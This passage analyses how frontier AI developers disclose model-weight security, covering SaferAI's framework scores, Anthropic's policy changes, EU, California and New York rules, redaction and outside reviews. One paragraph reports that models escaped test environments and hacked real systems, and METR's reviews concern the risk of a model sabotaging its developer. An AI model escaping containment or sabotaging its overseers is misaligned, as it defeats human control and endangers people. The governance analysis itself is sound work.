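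Anthropic scored 34 per cent overall, OpenAI 33 per cent and the median company 18 per cent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 per cent. The median leaves out six other companies that promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul but published none, so it overstates how well the industry as a whole performed.

Several of the criteria concern containment, SaferAI's term for security against theft of a model or its escape.

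| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Anthropic | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level of security required at each level of capability, in words | G42, 90% | Below 50% | OpenAI, 10% |
| The security measures themselves | Amazon, 74% | 40% | xAI and Naver, 0% |
| Proof that the measures reach the required level | Amazon, 50% | 25% | Eight of the twelve, 10% or less |
| Outside verification of this | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | 25% | No substantive process at the other ten |

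The scores show that a company can describe its security measures without saying which attackers they are meant to stop. OpenAI scored 40 per cent for its measures but 10 per cent for the level of security they should achieve. Meta scored 10 per cent for its measures and 75 per cent for the level. Google DeepMind also scored 75 per cent for the level, because it refers to RAND's security levels and explains why each applies. Even a good description is of limited use to overseers without proof and outside verification, and every company scored 50 per cent or less on those.

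The highest score in the table, G42's 90 per cent, needs some caution. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, earned it partly for writing that even a state-sponsored organisation should be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, a goal that RAND had judged out of reach against the best state operations. SaferAI scored whether a company states a requirement, not whether it can meet it, so a company can score higher by promising protection against state attackers than by honestly excluding them. SaferAI discloses that it also helped write G42's framework.

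The study covers documents, not practice, and it uses the version of Anthropic's policy from before the February 2026 rewrite. SaferAI's researchers conclude that current frameworks are better at helping a company learn than at holding it to account. The security scores support this, because outsiders can seldom tell from the text whether a company has kept its commitments.

### Whether publishing gaps has changed policy

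When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it hoped that "describing and publicizing" the gaps between its own protections and its recommendations for the industry would raise public awareness and so lead to better policy.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. This is evidence that publishing a policy can lead others to publish their own, but it doesn't show that admitting a weakness leads anyone to fix it. In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that its capability thresholds had not produced the consensus about risk it had hoped for, and that government action had been slow.

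The political mood changed later in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to foreign states copying weights. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November for legislation that could let a federal body decide when developers must pause training. Johnson connects the announcement with a voter backlash against AI in the midterm elections and with a summer in which several companies' models escaped their test environments, some of them hacking into real systems. House Democrats had already promised to make AI regulation a priority.

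A law or budget whose sponsors cited the published gap would be good evidence for Anthropic's hope. There appears to be no public example, but the clearest admission dates only from August 2026, and legislatures rarely act within four months.

### Admission in place of action

A company that has admitted it can't stop states may find it easier to carry on as before, because critics can no longer accuse it of hiding the weakness. This was a common complaint about the 2026 rewrite as a whole. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* called the rewrite a dramatic shift, because Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

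In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 and of protection against insiders up to the chief executive. But he read the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so readers have to trust the company. He argued that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the industry safe, then anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by its own account.

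Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is an example of acting on an admission. According to Johnson, the company found that its misuse filters fell short of the standard it thought more capable models needed, so it delayed a release by six weeks, with the option of a further delay in January. It has announced nothing similar over the theft of weights, though it says it can't stop the best-equipped thieves. The difference has a reasonable basis, since engineers can improve a filter in six weeks but SL4 might take years, and delaying a release for years would be a very different decision from delaying it for weeks.

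Publishing dated goals partly answers the objection. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes one that readers could judge. In February the company set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would be at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It reported success in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but it had published the criterion for success in advance. Its goal of launching "moonshot" security research had no comparable criterion.

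### Moving the boundary

A developer can also narrow a security standard's scope just before the standard applies to it. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and activated ASL-3 eight days later. It had already acknowledged, when it released the earlier model Claude Sonnet 3.7, that its next models might need ASL-3.

The timing raises the suspicion that the protections Anthropic had ready met the new wording but not the old one. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true, and there are innocent explanations. The company may have examined the clause closely only when it was about to apply it, and found that it didn't match the threats it cared about. It may also have met the old standard by temporary means that it didn't want to keep up.

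Outsiders could at least see the change, because Anthropic published the old and new versions with an explanation. Critics were objecting by the day after the activation. Developers with vaguer frameworks can weaken their commitments with fewer people noticing. During SaferAI's research, xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened commitments in their frameworks without a clear justification. Between February and August 2025, for instance, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. The researchers found such changes by comparing the versions line by line. A developer that narrows its scope could remove most of the suspicion by applying the change only to models it hasn't yet begun to test.

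Raising the threshold at which models need stronger protection leaves more models with weaker protection, even if the list of excluded attackers stays the same. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), described the weapons change as a relaxation. The threshold had covered models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that can replace scarce human expertise.

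### Leaving it to governments

An admission can also shift responsibility for the problem from a company to a government. Anthropic may be right that the strongest protections need collective action, but that argument gives a company a reason to wait.

Whether the admission is an excuse depends on what the company asks for. Companies most clearly need government help with a few tasks, such as identifying a foreign agent among job applicants. A developer that names these tasks tells officials what to do and implicitly accepts responsibility for the rest. A developer that says only that states are too strong for any company does neither. A request about weight security could be as specific as Amodei was about training pauses in November, when he named the federal body that might order them.

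Some people would rather governments did not help companies secure their models. One commenter on Habryka's post suggested that poor security might be good for the world, because companies would spend less on racing ahead if rivals could steal the result, and because other countries could inspect a stolen model for dangers. The commenter called this a terrible solution to the auditing problem, but perhaps the only one available. It is a poor trade, since a thief who can inspect the model can also use it without safeguards. Even so, two overseers can read the same admission and disagree about whether governments should help improve security.

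### Gaps that nobody mentions or notices

A company can admit only the weaknesses it knows about. According to iXBT, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations there. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk because the company hadn't yet discovered the fault. Anthropic later found no clearly malicious use, but conceded that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. The fault concerned misuse, not theft, but overseers depend on the same reports to learn about weight security, and they can be more confident that a weakness exists when Anthropic reports one than that none exists when it doesn't.

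Readers may also miss what Anthropic does tell them. The company placed at least one of its August sections on weight security deep in an appendix about monitoring internal use. iXBT picked out two details of the report as sensational, the faulty filters and the contractors who obtained a key to unreleased models, but neither concerns theft by states. Officials whose duty is to read such warnings can neglect them too, as the US Office of Personnel Management did for seven years.

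Specialists noticed the August exclusions, but the wider press seems not to have covered them until December, when the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's and Anthropic's security ratings.

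## What must be published and what can be shown only to overseers

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require developers of the most capable models to describe how they protect the weights, but neither the EU nor California nor New York requires a developer to publish a list of the attackers it can't stop. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because a company that signs it must decide which attackers it means to stop and show the regulator its decision.

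### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that hold it, but doesn't define "adequate". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Its lead drafters are independent experts appointed by the European Commission. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance by other means, and the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

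A signatory has to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it aims to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer should expect given what its models can do. States aren't named, but a developer whose models would be valuable to a state should arguably count states as expected attackers. The developer makes that judgement first. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final text leaves the security level to the developer.

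The code doesn't require a list of excluded attackers, though the regulator can partly infer one from the goal if it is precise. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard shows how hard that might be, because it covers some employees but not those with access to the weights. The code requires a goal that includes "insider threats" without specifying which insiders, so Anthropic could probably argue that ASL-3 complies. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to ask which attackers are excluded.

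A signatory must give the AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. It has to publish summaries of these documents only if the summaries are necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and it may remove anything from them that would weaken its security or expose commercial secrets. The summary of a model report must describe the security measures at a high level, but it does not have to repeat the Security Goal.

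Anyone, including a thief, can also learn from the code what controls to expect. ASIS lists controls such as an internal registry of every device that stores the weights, a block on copying weights to unmanaged devices, and regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or equipment. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose, but an intelligence service can still assume roughly this minimum at every signatory, whatever the company itself publishes.

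### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* summarises. The law refers to theft or tampering by "internal or external parties", so a developer must address both insiders and outsiders but can treat each as a single group. It could comply by listing its controls without mentioning criminal gangs or foreign governments.

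Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to ZwillGen. They must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A California official who later suspects a company hid something can therefore compare the two versions.

Some information goes only to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a report, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, about catastrophic risks from models that a developer uses internally. Lawmakers first planned to make these assessments public. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the final version instead sends summaries to the Office of Emergency Services and keeps them confidential.

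The office may never hear about a theft of weights. Under the law, as reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A California Assembly analysis notes that lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. If a spy copies the weights and runs them in another country without hurting anyone, the theft is not reportable, even if the developer finds out the next day. If someone is hurt, the notice must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use of a model was involved, according to Mayer Brown (2025), so it can leave out how the thief got in.

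The EU code is stricter here. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been injured.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, as potentially the second major state law of this kind. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for protections against misuse and unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", which is closer to naming a class of attacker than anything in SB 53. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law closely, which they did in early 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) reported that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to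 report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| | Must the developer name attackers it covers? | Must it name those it doesn't? | Can authorities punish a misleading security claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Yes, but it may keep the names out of its public summary | No | Yes, if it misleads the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | No, beyond addressing insiders and outsiders | No | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
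| New York, RAISE Act | No, if read like California's law | No | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The same questions apply to any further state measure, such as Illinois' SB 315, and to federal law, which could override the states. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. He thought it was stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

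*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would not require developers to name excluded attackers either. It recommends that developers describe their security programme publicly "at a general level" and give a government agency detailed documentation when it asks. Developers would also tell the agency what kinds of weakness their testers found and how far the repairs had progressed. The proposal names sophisticated state actors as a reason to protect weights, but a company could follow it without disclosing whether its protections would stop such actors. It goes further than California on theft, because any unauthorised copying of the weights would have to be reported within 15 days of discovery, whether or not anyone was hurt.

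### When a security claim becomes unlawful

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, according to PolicyRisk, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is a tenth of what an earlier version of the bill allowed.

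The easiest case is a bluff, where a developer claims SL4 although its own tests show SL3. The claim is false, and if the model could help someone build a weapon, the claim probably concerns catastrophic risk. Vague claims such as "strong security" are much safer for the company, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove them false.

A half-truth is harder to judge. Suppose a developer knows that a leading state could take the weights and writes only that its controls stop criminal groups. The statement is accurate, but the law also bans misleading statements, and a court would have to decide whether an ordinary reader would assume the protection extended to states. Disclosing that a leading state could take the weights removes that doubt. A developer therefore has this legal reason to publish the limits of its security only if it makes specific claims, and the law might even encourage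 other developers to stay vague.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be about $600 million. A Californian penalty of $1 million would be 0.005 per cent of the same revenue. A developer therefore has a much stronger financial reason to be accurate in the documents it shows only to European regulators than in those it publishes under Californian law.

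### Anthropic's rules on redaction

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the most detailed published arrangement for dividing information between the public and overseers. It lists law, trade secrets, public safety and privacy as reasons for redaction, but only as examples, so the list doesn't rule out any redaction. Weight security would mostly fall under public safety, which covers information that someone could exploit to cause harm.

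Anthropic's general promise to disclose each redaction dates from July 2026, although the company says its previous report already met that standard. An earlier example of such a disclosure is in the table of contents of its February 2026 report, where one entry reads only "[Appendix redacted]". The entry sits between an appendix on the ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels and one on weight security, which begins on the same page as the redacted appendix. An attacker might guess from this position that the redacted appendix concerns security. The guess could easily be wrong, but a company could prevent it by listing redacted appendices at the end.

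Anthropic also changed which employees see the full reports. Until July, it planned to share them with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Now at least 200 employees get the full version and the rest get one with minimal redactions, because some facts are important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share with everyone in a growing company. Employees with the full version can object if they think the public version hides too much. But a foreign intelligence service could approach any of them, so giving more employees access improves scrutiny while making the information harder to keep secret.

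*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* says that a reader with only the public information should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. This is a better test for a redaction than any list of reasons. In the earlier invented example of attempts by criminals and states, the annual chance of a theft was about 67 per cent with the states included and 10 per cent without. A reader can still arrive at 67 per cent if the developer redacts how a state would get in, but will arrive at 10 per cent if the developer redacts that a state probably could.

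Anthropic reportedly redacted the caveats on six of its ten security controls in August 2026, which may fail this test. Readers can't tell whether the caveats were minor, in which case they lose nothing, or serious enough that they would overestimate the protection. For example, one caveat might have been that the limit on outgoing data doesn't yet work on some clusters.

### What triggers an outside review

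Outside reviewers get the report with almost nothing removed. Under its policy, Anthropic may withhold material from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not because the material is sensitive or might leak. But a review is compulsory only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

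Anthropic appears not to have announced that any model has crossed that threshold. If it hasn't, no redaction so far has made a review compulsory. The other threshold at which it recommends roughly SL4, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts, doesn't trigger a review. Anthropic could therefore redact most of what it writes about protecting such a model, which it thinks the whole industry should secure against well-resourced attackers, without having to show the full text to an outsider under this rule.

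The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that oversees Anthropic, can fill this gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review of any Risk Report or section of one, including the weight-security appendix, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. But the trust could ask for a private review, and the public might then learn nothing from it.

Reviewers must have experience with evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities and behaviour. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and shouldn't depend on it and similar companies for all their income. They aren't required to know how to defend model weights against a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, so it could assign the security sections to a specialist.

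Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not disclose confidential information, including matters of national security and details such as a model's size. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. They also have to say what kind of material was redacted, whether the stated reasons are sound, and whether any of it matters to a disagreement they have with the company. A reviewer could write, "We think the risk of theft is higher than the report states, for a reason given in a passage we can't describe." Legislators would learn that there is a serious dispute without the reviewer revealing much about where a spy should look.

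### The reviews so far

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, starting with a 2025 pilot on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic (2025) redacted passages that it thought would help people misuse its models or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. METR and a team inside Anthropic saw all the redacted passages and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) also obtained further evidence from the company, in writing and in conversation, and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance.

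In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again after seeing an unredacted version. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers that section of the February Risk Report, states that the reviewers had five passages that the public did not, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers try to mark each place where non-public evidence affected their conclusions, which helps readers see how much depends on trust. The review has two versions because Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR promised a further update if the published changes affected its opinions.

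These reviews show that a company can let outsiders read confidential material and publish an opinion, but they don't establish that the weights are safe. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report has an appendix on weight security, which METR presumably received, but the reviewers were asked whether the model might act against the company. No completed public review appears to include a verdict on whether Anthropic could prevent the theft of its weights. The nearest equivalent is the set of ratings that the Financial Times reported in December, which Anthropic disputed.

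METR's reviews also started from arguments Anthropic had written, and reviewing those is easier than building an independent case. A reviewer can find the mistakes in a company's reasoning and still miss a danger the company never considered. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports for reasons similar to METR's but cautions that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Six ways to disclose a weakness

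Suppose the developer in the earlier invented claim, which expects to stop a criminal group from copying the weights of Model A, also knows of a weakness that only a state is likely to exploit. Its security team drafts this sentence:

> Our controls will probably not stop a leading state, which could tamper with replacement servers for our Ohio data centre because nobody inspects them on arrival.

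The company could publish the sentence as it stands or choose one of five alternatives.

| Way of disclosing it | What attackers learn | What overseers can verify | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full public statement | The class of attacker and the weak route | Specialists can examine the weakness; anyone can ask later about the repair | A thief uses the route before the repair |
| Public class, confidential detail | Roughly how large an operation they need | The public can check the scope; a regulator or auditor can check the evidence | The class gives away the route, or hides one that weaker attackers could use |
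| Confidential report to a regulator | Nothing, unless it leaks | The regulator can check everything it has the skill to understand | A break-in at the regulator, or a regulator that does nothing |
| Auditor's public verdict | Whether the defence meets a named standard | The public can check who the auditor is and who pays | The auditor wants the company's business next year |
| Industry-wide statement | The general level of defence, but no best target | Legislators can see a need for help | Nobody can hold one company to account |
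| Delayed publication | How the defences used to work | Whether the company repaired what it found | The news comes too late, or the weakness is still there |

A full public statement gives outside engineers the most information, but they can't do much with it in this case. The developer already knows that it needs to inspect its servers. Publication would mainly help if the developer refused to pay for inspections and outsiders had to pressure it.

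A confidential report keeps a developer's weak points from the public, but it creates another copy to steal. In January 2024, intruders got into an online tool in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and site security plans. CISA found no evidence that they had copied any of it, but warned the plants that they might have. A regulator that collected the weak points of every leading AI developer would be an equally attractive target, and one break-in would expose them all. The regulator could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive documents at each company's offices and keeping only its conclusions. Anthropic's June proposal would require outside evaluators to protect sensitive access to models in proportion to the harm a compromise could cause. The same principle should apply to an agency that holds developers' security plans.

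If everything stays confidential, the public can't tell whether a regulator is doing its job. A legislator who asks about Ohio would be told only that the regulator is dealing with it. At a minimum, the regulator could publish how many weaknesses developers have reported, how many remain open after a year and how many penalties it has imposed.

A pass from a strict auditor is stronger evidence that a developer meets a standard than a pass from a lenient one, but the two certificates would look the same. Suppose half of all developers meet the standard they claim, and a strict auditor passes 95 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a developer meets the standard from 50 to 83 per cent. If a lenient auditor also passes 95 per cent of those who meet the standard, but 80 per cent of the rest, a pass raises the chance only to 54 per cent.

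A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how to make auditors stricter. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a trial in which some auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a common fund, and told that someone might repeat their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they inspected went on to pollute less. Anthropic has proposed assigning highly rated evaluators to AI companies at random and pooling the funding, to stop companies "shopping" for a lenient evaluator. The repeat checks would be harder to copy, because few people have the skill and clearance to repeat a test of defences against state attackers.

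An industry-wide statement that names no company keeps a candid developer from becoming the preferred target. In the earlier invented numbers, a poorly informed intelligence service put its chance of success at 0.50 against any developer. If a trade body announced that three of five developers were at SL3 and two at SL4, the estimate would rise to $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.64$ for each of them, but the service still wouldn't know which to attack. With only five companies, though, if two publicly claim SL4 and an auditor confirms it, everyone can tell that the other three are at SL3.

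California will try a version of this from 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services must start publishing a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. A theft counts only if someone is hurt, so the report may contain no thefts even in a year when several took place, and readers could easily conclude that there were none.

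Delaying publication makes sense when the developer can repair the weakness in the meantime. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report mostly described the situation up to 20 August, and METR's review appeared on 28 October, about ten weeks later. Ten weeks is long enough to start inspecting servers but far too short to build defences against a leading state. A developer that waited until admitting this weakness was harmless might publish the admission years too late for a legislature to act. Developers therefore have reason to delay publishing the route an attacker could take, but very little reason to delay naming the class of attacker their security claim excludes.

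### Rewriting the sentence

For the invented weakness, a public class of attacker with confidential detail seems the best choice, combined with a verdict from an auditor who has seen the detail. The developer could publish this instead:

> Until the end of June, we do not expect our controls to stop an operation with about 100 experienced people, a year to work and a state's resources.

The new sentence leaves out the servers, the site and the missing inspection. It keeps the admission but replaces "a leading state" with RAND's description of an OC4 operation, so that nobody can take it to cover every government attack. A regulator would receive the original sentence and the date inspections will begin.

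The auditor could add that it had seen the evidence for both the claim about criminals and the admission about states, and that nothing withheld from the public would change a reader's view of the risk. If the auditor couldn't honestly write that, the developer would have withheld too much.

Leaving the attack route out of the published admission is sometimes dishonest. Suppose any of 20 engineers could approve her own request to copy the weights. A state could recruit one of them, but so could a criminal group with enough money for a bribe. The developer's claim to stop criminal groups would then be doubtful, and an admission rewritten to mention only large state operations would hide the problem. In California, a developer that knew this could hardly claim to be acting in good faith. It would have to withdraw the claim about criminals or fix the approval system before publishing either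 the claim or the admission.

Some exclusions can't be stated without revealing a possible route of attack. Excluding "employees with access to the weights", for example, tells a spy whom to approach. But a company that dropped the phrase would mislead its overseers about a large part of the risk, so it should keep the phrase in the published claim. The number of such employees, the teams they work in and the weakest checks on them belong in the confidential report.
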